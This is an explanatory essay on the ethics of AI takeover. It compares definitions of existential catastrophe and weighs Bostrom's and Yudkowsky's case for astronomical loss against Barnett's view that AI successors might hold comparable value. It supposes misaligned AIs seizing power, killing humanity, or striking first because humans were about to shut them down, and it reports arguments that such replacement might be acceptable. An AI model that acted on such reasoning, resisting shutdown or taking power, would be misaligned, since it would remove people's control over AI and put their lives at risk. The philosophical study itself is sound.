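# Would an AI takeover be an astronomical catastrophe or one limited to people now alive?

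## What an AI takeover is and what could be lost in one

An AI takeover is an event in which artificial intelligence systems seize control of civilisation from humans. People who worry about it usually fear both that billions of people might die and that humans would no longer decide what happens over the very long future that could follow. AIs that killed everyone might still go on to run a civilisation for billions of years, and that civilisation might be full of lives worth living or might contain no experience at all. A takeover might therefore be comparable to the end of all life on Earth, or it might be an enormous crime whose victims are mainly the people alive at the time. Which is right depends on what such a civilisation would be like and on some old disagreements in ethics.

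### Takeover, extinction and loss of power

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines an AI takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilisation. Greenblatt counts AIs as misaligned if they end up going egregiously against their developer's intentions and no other group of humans controls them. The definition excludes cases where AIs gain this power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the bargain.

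If a general used obedient AIs to seize the world, that would be a human coup, not an AI takeover. If people sold their land and factories over a century to AIs that paid the agreed price, the AIs would end up with the power, but that wouldn't be a takeover either. Greenblatt also excludes futures in which digital post-humans, such as computer emulations of human brains, hold an appreciable share of power.

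This definition doesn't require anyone to die, so AIs could take over and leave many people alive. Greenblatt defines human extinction separately, as every human in the universe being dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. "Dead" here includes a person whom AIs have rewired, without informed consent, into somebody with wildly different preferences, but not a person who agreed to have their mind copied into a computer. Greenblatt guesses that about half of people would die in a takeover, with a 25% chance of human extinction.

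*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could also lose power without any takeover. It argues that economies and states serve human needs fairly well at present partly because they cannot run without human work. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to give them a say, and that reason becomes much weaker if the taxes come from AI profits instead. Firms that replace people with better and cheaper machines outcompete firms that do not, so human influence declines even if no AI plots to seize it. The result might be what the paper calls relative disempowerment, where people stay rich but their share of economic influence shrinks towards nothing, or absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs despite living in a wealthy economy.

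Loss of human power is therefore a wider category than takeover. Such a loss would have to be permanent to rank alongside extinction, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this is a demanding condition. People delegate decisions all the time, and this becomes permanent disempowerment only when they have no realistic way to take the decisions back.

### Existential catastrophe

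The remaining term is harder to define because it is partly a judgement of value. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) described an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord lists three possible forms: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible condition with little or no value.

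Passages collected in *Are existential risks just about humanity?* show that neither Ord nor Bostrom insists on preserving the biological species. Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Bostrom holds that if our descendants changed so much that they no longer belonged to *Homo sapiens*, this need not be a catastrophe in any sense.

It can be unclear whether humanity has lost its potential, though. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If humanity still has its potential under the regime, the definition leaves out the sort of disaster that people most want to avoid. If humanity has lost its potential, a later escape would show that the loss was never permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead define an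 existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. If the chance of escape is 1%, nearly all the expected value is lost when the regime takes power, even if humanity later escapes.

The same trouble arises for takeover if potential means the best future still possible. Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that wonderful futures would remain "open" to an AI regime in the sense that the AIs could bring them about if they wanted to, however unlikely that is. A takeover might then not destroy any potential. That seems wrong, which is a reason to consider how likely those futures are.

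The fullest treatment of these options is by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, who ends up preferring a version of the expected-value definition. Leaving aside a further condition that the loss be permanent, an event $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

$$V - V_C > \alpha\,(V - V_X)$$

where $V$ is the expected value of the future as things stand, $V_C$ is what it would be if $C$ happened, and $V_X$ is what it would be if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. The number $\alpha$ marks what counts as a "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% and thinks 50% would also be reasonable. $V_C$ has to reflect what the event would bring about, as opposed to what news of the event would reveal. If a resistance movement discovers that the dictatorship it is fighting can never fall, its hopes collapse, but the catastrophe happened earlier,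 when the dictators took over.

Greaves says directly that human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe on a definition of this kind. On this account, humans are special from an impartial standpoint because they combine intelligence with a high capacity for well-being. If beings with both properties replaced us, including beings we had built, that need not be a catastrophe. "Humanity" in the formula is therefore shorthand for Earth-originating intelligent, sentient life, and $V_X$ is the value of a future without such life.

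In this example, which uses invented numbers, $V_X$ is zero and humans would stay in control without a takeover. The value difference, or $d$, is the share of that human-run future's value that a takeover would destroy, in expectation. If AIs would kill everyone and then build a civilisation such that the whole course of events, deaths included, was worth 95% as much as the human-run future, $d$ is 0.05 and the takeover is not an existential catastrophe at either the 50% or the 90% threshold. If the figure is 30%, $d$ is 0.7, and the takeover qualifies at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% one. If the AI-run future would be better than the human-run one, $d$ is negative. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the word "eucatastrophe" for an event that leaves much more expected value after it than before. It is a strange word for an event that kills eight billion people, and anyone who finds that use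 intolerable has some reason to doubt either the definition or the theory of value it relies on.

### Four outcomes

Four imagined outcomes make it easier to keep these ideas apart:

- (a) An asteroid ends all complex life on Earth.
- (b) AIs kill every human and found a lasting civilisation of conscious beings.
- (c) AIs kill every human and found a lasting order in which nobody is conscious.
- (d) AIs take control and leave people alive but without power.

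If the AIs in (b), (c) and (d) are misaligned and seize their power, the labels fall out as follows.

| Outcome | AI takeover | Human extinction | Survivors without power | Existential catastrophe, as a large loss of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Asteroid | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| (b) Conscious successors | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on how good the AI-run future is |
| (c) Unconscious successors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if only conscious beings matter |
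| (d) Humans alive, AIs in control | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on what the AIs do, and for how long |

The last column is based on an impartial view of value, on which it does not matter whose lives go well or when. The asteroid is the easy case to judge on this view. It has to end all complex life, not just human life, because otherwise another intelligent species might evolve on Earth and take our place.

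The definitions start to give different results in (b). A moral patient is a being whose welfare or preferences matter for its own sake, and a moral agent is a being that can respond to moral reasons. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. The conscious beings in (b) would be moral patients if their lives could go well or badly for them, and much of the value in Greaves's sense would survive if large numbers of them had high welfare. But Ord extends "humanity" to new moral *agents*, and a civilisation of conscious AIs might be unable to respond to moral reasons. In that case, (b) could destroy humanity's potential in Ord's sense even if much of the value in Greaves's sense survived.

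Outcome (c) exposes a gap in Bostrom's wording. Someone might argue that intelligent life has not been annihilated, because it survives in the form of machines. Outcome (c) would then have to meet the second half of the definition, which it does because a world in which nobody ever experiences anything has permanently lost its potential, at least on the common view that only conscious beings have welfare. Greaves notes in a footnote that AIs without feelings might still create large numbers of happy beings of some other kind, in which case their takeover need not be a catastrophe. Outcome (c) excludes this possibility by stipulation.

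Outcome (d) covers a very wide range of futures. People might live in comfort or in misery, and we could infer almost nothing about the rest of the future from their survival, since Greenblatt estimates that keeping them alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. The AIs might use the remainder to create flourishing minds or nothing of value. Many writers nonetheless call (d) an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues consider lasting disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's. Carlsmith assumes that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, but concedes that someone optimistic about the future the AIs would create could reject this premise. Part of his concern is that, although sharing power with AIs may turn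 out to be right, humanity should choose it deliberately and with some understanding of what is at stake.

### Whose welfare counts

All of these definitions leave "value" undefined, and ethical theories define it very differently. According to total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, whoever has it and whenever they live, so creating a happy being is a gain. A happy life a million years from now adds as much as an equally happy life today, and an AI's happiness, if it can have any, adds as much as the same amount of human happiness. For a total utilitarian, (a) and (c) are losses of nearly everything, while (b) might be a small loss or none.

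On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Creating happy people is not in itself a gain, so extinction is no worse for preventing trillions of future lives. As Bostrom puts the position, extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse. Most people of the distant future don't count, because almost any large choice changes who has children with whom and when, and so changes which people ever exist. On this view, (a), (b) and (c) are about equally bad because everyone dies in each. Outcome (d) could be far better than any of them if the survivors live decently.

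Two people can both call a takeover an existential catastrophe and still differ about its size by many orders of magnitude, because Greaves's formula concerns the *fraction* of value that an event destroys. On a person-affecting view, the value at stake consists mainly of the lives of people now alive, so AIs that killed them all would meet the condition in (b) just as the asteroid does in (a). The loss would still be billions of lives, not the vastly larger number that the future might hold. Greaves acknowledges that the definition picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad.

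The size of the catastrophe affects how much delay in AI development a given fall in risk would justify. That became a political question in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies (1,324 of them, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026)) asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Suppose that a ten-year delay would cut the risk of takeover from 2% to 1%. By Bostrom's calculation, a total utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to remove one percentage point of existential risk, and so should readily accept ten years if a takeover would be an astronomical catastrophe. Someone who puts existing people first has to weigh the lower risk against the deaths from old age and disease that advanced technology might have prevented if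 it had arrived ten years sooner.

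## The case that takeover would be an astronomical loss

The idea that a takeover could destroy almost everything of value grew out of an older argument about nuclear war. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater.

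Parfit believed that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought most people would disagree, and they would be right if only the deaths counted. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion, and killing everyone would add only another 80 million. But killing everyone would also end human history, which may have barely begun. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion. If that whole possible history took a day, everything so far would have taken less than a second. The survivors of the 99% war and their descendants might still live out the rest of it.

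Parfit pointed out that two very different groups could agree with this. Classical utilitarians, such as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, would say that extinction is so bad because of all the happiness it prevents. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would say that extinction is so bad because the greatest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead. Parfit's example was non-religious ethics, which might advance the most because few people had studied it systematically before about 1960.

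An AI takeover doesn't fit neatly into this comparison. AIs that killed everyone would kill as many people as the total war, but history would continue with AIs in place of humans. The AIs would presumably do a great deal of science, so someone who cares mainly about achievements might think that part of what matters had survived. We need some reason to think that what came afterwards would be worth little before we can treat such a takeover like the total war.

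### How many lives are at stake

Bostrom extended Parfit's argument from the Earth to the stars around it. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly $10^{13}$ stars. Suppose that about $10^{10}$ people could live around an average star. The supercluster would then have room for

$$10^{13} \times 10^{10} = 10^{23}$$

biological humans at any one time, over ten trillion times the present population. A century lasts about three billion seconds, so if each of these people lived for a century, more than $10^{13}$ lives would go unlived for every second that the supercluster stayed empty.

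The number is far larger if people could live as computer simulations. Bostrom used an estimate that a star's resources could power $10^{42}$ computer operations per second, and that a human brain performs about $10^{17}$ or fewer. That gives $10^{25}$ minds per star, or $10^{38}$ in the supercluster, which is a million billion times the biological figure. Bostrom also mentioned Milan Ćirković's higher estimate of $10^{46}$ lives lost per century of delay, but thought it a poor lower bound because it assumed that a civilisation could use all the wasted entropy, which no known technology comes close to doing. The argument depends only on the numbers being huge and the lives being worth living. Bostrom considered the second assumption modest, since most people think that even today's lives usually are worth living.

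Bostrom argued that never settling the supercluster is a far greater danger than settling it late. Settling it one second earlier would let over ten trillion more people live, but the delays we could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years.

The exchange rate of one percentage point of risk for 10 million years of delay follows from a simple calculation, which Bostrom left to the reader. Let $T$ be the number of years for which a spacefaring civilisation could last, and assume that it produces value at a steady rate. A delay of $D$ years loses the fraction $D/T$ of the total. Removing one percentage point of extinction risk gains about 1% of the total. The two balance when

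$$\frac{D}{T} = 0.01, \quad \text{so} \quad D = 0.01 \times T$$

If $T$ is a billion years, $D$ is 10 million years, and $D$ is several times larger if $T$ is several billion years. A ten-year delay loses a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future. If that delay cut the risk of takeover from 2% to 1%, it would gain about a hundredth of the future, a million times what it loses. These figures assume that a takeover destroys all of the future's value, as extinction would if nothing replaced us, so that the value difference $d$ is 1.

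Bostrom concluded that total utilitarians can shorten their maxim, "maximise expected welfare", to "minimise existential risk". People with other ethical views may reach nearly the same conclusion. For example, if a good life consists of friendship, character and appreciation of beauty as well as pleasure, Bostrom's reasoning still applies as long as more good lives keep adding value and later lives don't count for less. It can even hold with some discounting of the future, and with some goods, such as diversity, that add less and less value as the population grows. The reasoning changes considerably on a person-affecting view.

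A reader who distrusts such big numbers might hold that beyond some population, perhaps ten billion, extra happy people living at the same time add no value. Parfit took this idea seriously as a possible way to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, which is total utilitarianism's implication that, for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Such a limit would make the $10^{23}$ people far less important, but it would not defeat Parfit's own argument about extinction, because each new century would still add value and there could be ten million centuries.

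Parfit rejected the ceiling anyway. Suffering has no such limit, since one more person in agony is always bad. He considered an enormous, flourishing population in which one person in ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living. If all these people lived in the same century, the value of their happiness would reach the ceiling while the badness of the suffering kept growing, so the outcome would be very bad. If the same lives were spread over many centuries, it would be very good. Parfit could not believe that timing mattered so much, but he had not found a theory that avoided both this result and the Repugnant Conclusion. The arithmetic therefore depends on a theory with a serious known problem, and the ceiling, which is the obvious repair, has a serious problem too.

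### From extinction to takeover

Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. The future could be vast.
2. Future lives count as much as present ones.
3. An AI takeover would remove most of the future's value, so that $d$ is close to 1.
4. The loss would be permanent.

If all of these are true, a takeover would destroy most of an astronomical amount of value, and the deaths of everyone alive would be a tiny part of the loss. Bostrom's star counts support the claim that the future could be vast. Total utilitarians accept that future lives count equally, but holders of person-affecting views mostly don't. Permanence depends on whether the AIs' aims would become fixed. The remaining claim, about $d$, is where a takeover differs most from other disasters.

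An asteroid that ended all complex life would plainly destroy the future's value. An AI takeover, by contrast, would leave computers, factories and agents with plans for using them, and those agents might settle every star that humans would have settled. Bostrom wrote about the risk that we might never colonise space, and his paper's abstract equated safety with the probability that colonisation will eventually happen. An AI-run civilisation could easily meet that standard. But utilitarians want worthwhile lives, and we can't tell from the number of stars settled whether AIs would create any.

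The largest figures are also in tension with the quickest defence of a high $d$, which is that an AI-run future would be worthless because machines have no feelings. The $10^{38}$ figure assumes that computers can host lives worth living, so anyone who relies on it can't dismiss a civilisation as worthless merely because it runs on computers. Someone who believes that only biological creatures have experiences can do so, provided the AIs wouldn't breed happy animals, but must then use the $10^{23}$ figure. That is still a very large number, so this combination of views is at least coherent.

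The best-known defenders of a high $d$ accept that machines could matter morally. They argue instead that AIs in power would be unlikely to want the things that make a future good.

### The fragility of value

*Value is Fragile* (2009) is the classic statement of this argument. It was written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI. He claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. Metamorals are roughly the standards we use to criticise and revise our morals.

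The essay imagines minds that have nearly everything we care about and lack a single part:

- One mind lacks boredom. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- Another wants the feelings that humans enjoy, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels as though it has made a discovery or helped a friend, and has done neither.
- A third values everything we do except experience itself. It makes real discoveries, and there is nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted to not knowing whether such a mind is possible.

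Yudkowsky thinks that in each case, losing the one part makes the whole future worthless or close to it. Value is fragile in this sense. He claims that more than one part is essential in this way, not that every part is.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent mind would see itself as wasting the universe only if it had some standard by which to call this a waste. An AI that wants only paperclips chooses whatever action leads to the most paperclips, and the thought "this is pointless" wouldn't change its choice unless it already cared about having a point. On Yudkowsky's account, wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity that evolution happened to give us, even though boredom looks like something any intelligent agent would need. An efficient agent does need to explore its options for a while, but once further search isn't worthwhile, it does best by its own standards to repeat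 the best option it has found. Good things exist because somebody who values them makes them, so if nobody with power values them, we have no reason to expect them.

That last step seems right to me, within limits, and it would be strange if an indifferent AI produced a flourishing civilisation by accident.

 

It is more doubtful that losing one part of value ruins the rest, because that depends on how the parts combine. In a toy model, a future gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of consciousness, variety and contact with reality. If its value is the product of the three scores, a zero on any of them makes the whole future worthless. Yudkowsky's argument requires something like this. If its value is the average of the scores, a future that lacks one part and is otherwise perfect keeps two thirds of its value, and $d$ is only about 0.33.

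This is plausible for consciousness, since most people think discoveries and friendships are worth little if nobody experiences them. It is much less plausible for boredom, because a total utilitarian who thinks welfare is pleasure would regard one blissful experience, replayed across $10^{13}$ stars, as an enormous good and perhaps the best use of those stars. So some of the people most inclined to accept Bostrom's arithmetic have reason to reject Yudkowsky's example of boredom.

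A defender can reply that real AIs might lack far more than one part of human values, and that a universe of paperclips would contain nothing we value. If so, the argument depends on how far the AIs' aims are from ours, and the fragility of value adds little to it.

If value is fragile, a human-run future could also lose most of it, because people disagree about what matters and whoever ended up in charge might leave out something essential. If near misses are worthless and humans have only a 10% chance of avoiding one, the expected loss from a takeover is a tenth of what the star counts suggest. The fraction lost, $d$, could still be close to 1, but the total at stake would be smaller. Yudkowsky would say that humans at least have the standards they need to notice and correct such mistakes, since any criterion for improving on human morals has to come from human brains. How much this helps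 depends on whether the people in power would use those standards.

### Would AIs make room for others?

Some people see this view as prejudice. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AIs by reward), has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all and humans turned out not to be the final form of intelligent life. According to the *New York Times*, Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) quote both men and try to answer them in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

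Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they share the ideal behind the complaint. They care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They think humanity should build superintelligence one day, and they would regard a future locked into the values of 21st-century humans as dystopian. They call this openness to other kinds of mind cosmopolitanism, and they worry that most possible minds don't share it. An AI without it would probably take all the resources within reach and leave no space for humans, other AIs or young alien civilisations. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, because people who want a diverse future can't give absolute power to a mind that would eliminate diversity.

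Soares (2023) had made the same point more personally in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the future and had their own sort of fun, even if a human could barely understand it. But this concern for others, Soares wrote, is "written in our hearts; it's not written in the stars". We may wish an ant queen well without her wishing us anything in return.

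Soares also wrote a parable against the hope that an AI's aims would at least be complicated. In it, an AI kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows. No two puppets ever say the same thing, so the shows are complex in the technical sense. But the shows have no audience, and neither the puppets nor the AI that designed them ever feel anything.

The weak point in this answer is its inference that a future controlled by an intolerant mind would be worthless. A mind that makes no room for others might still have an excellent life, or make billions of happy copies of itself. Human conquerors have often refused to tolerate their neighbours, yet their descendants' lives were worth living. If one selfish but contented kind of being took over the whole universe, that would be a terrible crime and a sad loss of variety, but a total utilitarian would still have to count the beings' contentment.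 To support a $d$ near 1, Yudkowsky and Soares would also have to claim that the winners would be unconscious or joyless.

They do make that claim, though less confidently than they claim that a superintelligence would kill us. In *Losing the Future* (2025), another supplement to the book, they guess that efficient thought doesn't require consciousness, so an AI would keep consciousness only if it valued it. They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still. Happiness alone would not satisfy them either. If AIs filled the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, they would call it a tragedy compared with what might have been, whereas a utilitarian who values only pleasure might call it a triumph.

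"Most possible minds" may also be the wrong group to consider, because developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for behaving in ways people like, rather than drawing them at random from the space of possible minds. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no known law guarantees that this kind of training will produce a caring mind, let alone one that stays caring as it grows more powerful. Their reply is a good reason not to be sure that AIs will be kind, but it doesn't show that they won't be. The likelihood of each outcome has to be judged from evidence about the goals AIs actually have.

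In the discussion under Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that Soares had misunderstood people like Sutton and the economist Robin Hanson. In Christiano's summary, they think humans and AIs probably do want different things, and that it would be better from a human perspective if humans got their way. But they think we shouldn't insist on that whatever the consequences, or try to keep AIs as slaves forever, because we wouldn't want to be treated that way if our positions were reversed. We have also benefited from changes in values that our ancestors would sometimes have preferred to prevent. On this view, the paperclip example seems to be a counterexample only because whatever the AIs make is assumed to be sterile and uninteresting. Christiano himself thought a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions and that we should strongly avoid it.

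The case for an astronomical loss holds even with a good deal of this doubt. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AIs in power would build a future as good as a human-run one, and an 80% chance that their future would be worth nothing. The 20% figure is invented, but it is compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's guess about happy experiences. Then $d$ is 0.8, and a total utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's numbers would expect a takeover to cause a loss equivalent to $8 \times 10^{22}$ people at any one time.

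## The case that takeover would be a disaster mainly for people now alive

The whole loss in that calculation comes from the invented 80% chance of a worthless future. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thinks that people who worry about takeover have given too little evidence for assumptions of this kind. He argues mostly with effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In February 2024 he pointed out to them in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts, that AI is an unusual existential risk because other beings would replace humans. He gave the argument at length in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) and returned to it in 2025.

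### Barnett's argument

Bostrom's figures compare a full universe with an empty one. An asteroid could leave the universe empty, but Barnett expects AIs that took over to build a civilisation among the stars. He concludes that the figures don't apply to a takeover until somebody shows that this civilisation would be worth much less than ours.

He then asks how a total utilitarian should compare the two civilisations. Hedonistic utilitarians count a being's pleasure and suffering, and preference utilitarians count whether it gets what it wants. Neither cares what species the being is. Aligning AIs with humans changes what the AIs want, but doesn't by itself make them more likely to get it or to enjoy getting it.

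The remaining premise is that we have no strong reason to expect less welfare under AIs than under humans. Barnett thinks that future AIs will probably be conscious and that a strange goal can still be part of a good life. A luxury wristwatch matters no more than a paperclip, but somebody who longs for one may be delighted to get it. A civilisation of conscious paperclip makers might be delighted in the same way. He also doubts that AIs would want anything as strange as paperclips, because developers train them on a vast amount of human writing, which is full of ideas about what is worth having.

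Barnett also thinks humans set a low standard for AIs to match. People run factory farms, and most would rather keep a forest than replace it with data centres full of happy minds. He knows of no country that has tried the drastic measures to raise birth rates that a strict total utilitarian might recommend. If humans stay in control, he expects them to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs working for them were conscious would then depend mainly on whether conscious or unconscious AIs did the job more cheaply, as it would in an economy that AIs owned.

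If all this is right, the value difference $d$ might be close to zero, and it could be positive or negative. The only sure loss is the death or subjection of the people alive at the time. In the example of the ten-year delay, cutting the risk of takeover from 2% to 1% would spare living people a one-percentage-point risk of dying or losing their freedom, rather than gain a hundredth of the future's value. But Barnett thinks more of them would die waiting for better medicine.

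In the discussion of the 2024 post, Greenblatt objected that Barnett was focusing on the wrong source of value. Anyone who set out to create good lives could produce far more welfare with a given amount of computing than would arise by accident in machines that exist to make goods. The small share of resources that altruists control might therefore matter more than everyone else's consumption combined. Barnett answered that an AI's happiness counts the same whether the AI brought it about itself or someone else did so out of kindness. That's true, but Greenblatt's point was largely about how many happy beings there would be, since beings that care only about their own happiness have no reason to fill galaxies with others.

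The word "unaligned" is also a problem, because Barnett uses it for AIs that don't share the exact preferences of their makers or users, much as an employee doesn't share the boss's. He assumes that developers have already trained these AIs to be helpful and to fit into human society. He thinks any AI is unlikely to overthrow the world's governments by surprise, and expects AIs to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and buy property instead. Greenblatt's definition of takeover wouldn't include AIs coming to own nearly everything that way. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the post with Barnett, said they might well agree about such AIs, since Shah would call that outcome fairly successful alignment.

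AIs that killed or subdued everyone would have to care less about human lives than about whatever they gained by the attack, so they would be less likely than typical AIs to have absorbed the rest of human morality from their training. This isn't conclusive, though. They might have struck first because humans were about to shut them down, and still wish their own kind well. But evidence that a typical, imperfectly aligned AI has decent values is much weaker evidence about AIs that had taken over.

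Barnett's claims are more limited than his critics sometimes took them to be. He calls the death of everyone alive a moral disaster, even if the AIs that followed mattered as much as we do. He would probably refuse a cure for ageing if it raised the chance of human extinction by 40 percentage points. He also grants that someone could build a consistent utilitarian case for delay by arguing that AIs wouldn't be conscious, that misaligned ones would cause immense suffering, or that humans are more likely to pursue utilitarian goals. But he complains that supporters of delay seldom argue for any of these claims and tend to take their conclusion for granted.

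### What three moral views recommend

Barnett thinks much of the disagreement comes from people running together three moral views, which give different advice about alignment research and about delay. These are his best guesses about what each implies:

| Moral view | Work on aligning AI | Delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism with concern for the long-term future | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear, plausibly neutral if the purpose is alignment |
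| Preserving the human species for its own sake | Clearly worthwhile in nearly every case | Clearly worthwhile unless the danger to the species is negligible |
| Putting people who exist now, or soon will, first | Clearly worthwhile in nearly every case | Probably harmful if the chance of extinction, or something about as bad, is below one in three |

The last two views agree about alignment research, because AIs that share human preferences will presumably try not to kill people, but they disagree about delay. Someone who cares most about the species might accept a hundred-year wait for a cure for ageing, and billions of early deaths, to make human extinction one percentage point less likely. That trade would seem monstrous to someone who puts existing people first.

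The one-in-three threshold comes from a model by the economist Chad Jones. It is high partly because extra wealth in the model can be worth a lot even to people who are already rich. Jones finds that, under more cautious assumptions about wealth, people should accept much less risk unless AI also lengthens their lives. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could help existing people if it made AI much safer, but he doubts it would.

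Barnett is drawn to the first and third views and rejects the second, the only one he thinks clearly supports a long delay. But "unclear" in the first row expresses his judgement about what AIs would be like and doesn't follow from utilitarianism. A total utilitarian who expects an AI-run future to be nearly worthless would write "extremely valuable" in the same cells without caring about the human species at all, and Bostrom's arithmetic would then apply in full.

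When Shah pressed him, Barnett put the chance that alignment work is harmful by total utilitarian standards at over 30%, and perhaps over 40%. These figures are high for work that many people regard as obviously good, but they still imply that the work is more likely than not to be neutral or helpful. Whether this uncertainty makes the two futures equal in expected value is a separate question.

### Replacement by children and replacement by AIs

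Barnett's most memorable argument starts from the fact that everyone dies anyway. He calls the set of humans alive today "shumanity". In about a century, unless medicine changes a great deal, shumanity will be gone, and people who don't yet exist will run the world and want things that we don't. Each of those deaths is bad, but we don't call the whole process an existential catastrophe. If AIs replaced us, we would also all die and others would carry on. Barnett therefore thinks a takeover is more like the turnover of generations than like an asteroid strike.

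He is right that everyone dying can't by itself explain why extinction would be so much worse than the normal course of events. But in a takeover, people might die decades early and by violence, which would matter enormously to them, even if a total utilitarian counts it as a small part of the sum. The successors would also be different, since nobody would have brought up the AIs in quite the way parents bring up the next generation.

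The economist Robin Hanson denies that this second difference is as great as it looks. He argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) that human cultures vary enormously and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Our human descendants would then soon have values very unlike ours, possibly while we were still alive and much weaker than they were. Hanson concedes that a single AI that suddenly conquered everything would be less likely than a whole society of descendants to respect the property of obsolete humans. But when he asks people why they fear AIs so much more than future humans, he finds that most say future humans must share far more of our values but can't explain much about why.

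Shah did try to explain it, with a toy model. Suppose there are a million values that one could express in human moral concepts. Humanity holds a thousand of them, one of which is Shah's own. If humans stay in control and weight these values equally, Shah's gets a weight of 1/1,000. Now suppose that AIs take over with a thousand values picked at random from the million. The chance that Shah's is among them is 1/1,000, and it would then get a weight of 1/1,000, so its expected weight is

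$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

which is a thousand times lower. The model doesn't assume that Shah's value is correct, or special in any way. Anyone whose values already have some influence should expect to lose by a fresh draw.

Barnett replied that each human generation also partly forms its values anew. He pointed out that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago, so it might disappear again even if humans stay in charge. On this view, anyone who worries about AIs changing our values should worry almost as much about our great-grandchildren changing them. Shah accepted that it would be terrible if future people cared only for glory in war, but he expected them to have much more in common with us than AIs would, because they would share more of our background. A value that suits many different human cultures might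 not suit AIs.

Barnett concluded from the same premise that people who want today's values to last should try to keep today's people alive, which would favour faster medical progress. Shah thought spreading the values would be much more sensible. That seems right, since many people alive today oppose any given value and many future people could learn it.

Barnett's other answer, which is more damaging to the toy model, is that AIs won't have random values because developers will have shaped them with human data and feedback. Suppose AIs are equally likely to take on humanity's thousand values in training or to end up with a random thousand. The expected weight on Shah's value rises to slightly more than 1/2,000, and the loss falls from 99.9% to about half. The result depends almost entirely on how likely AIs are to inherit our values, which the model leaves open.

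Greenblatt guessed that a future left to other humans might be worth 5 to 20 times less than one that followed Greenblatt's own considered values, and a future left to misaligned AIs 20 to 100 times less. If we compare the low ends with each other and the high ends with each other, the AI-run future is worth a quarter or a fifth of the human-run one, so $d$ is 0.75 or 0.8. These are one person's rough guesses, but they show that someone can take Barnett's point about human generations seriously, and expect other humans to waste most of the future, without thinking that AIs would do equally well.

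### The charge of speciesism

Barnett suspects that many people treat replacement by AIs as if it were the end of everything because they value the human species for its own sake. He argues that impartial utilitarianism doesn't require this, and that concern for living people would make them worry more about the deaths that delay causes. He compares them to nationalists who put the survival of their nation above the welfare of the people in it.

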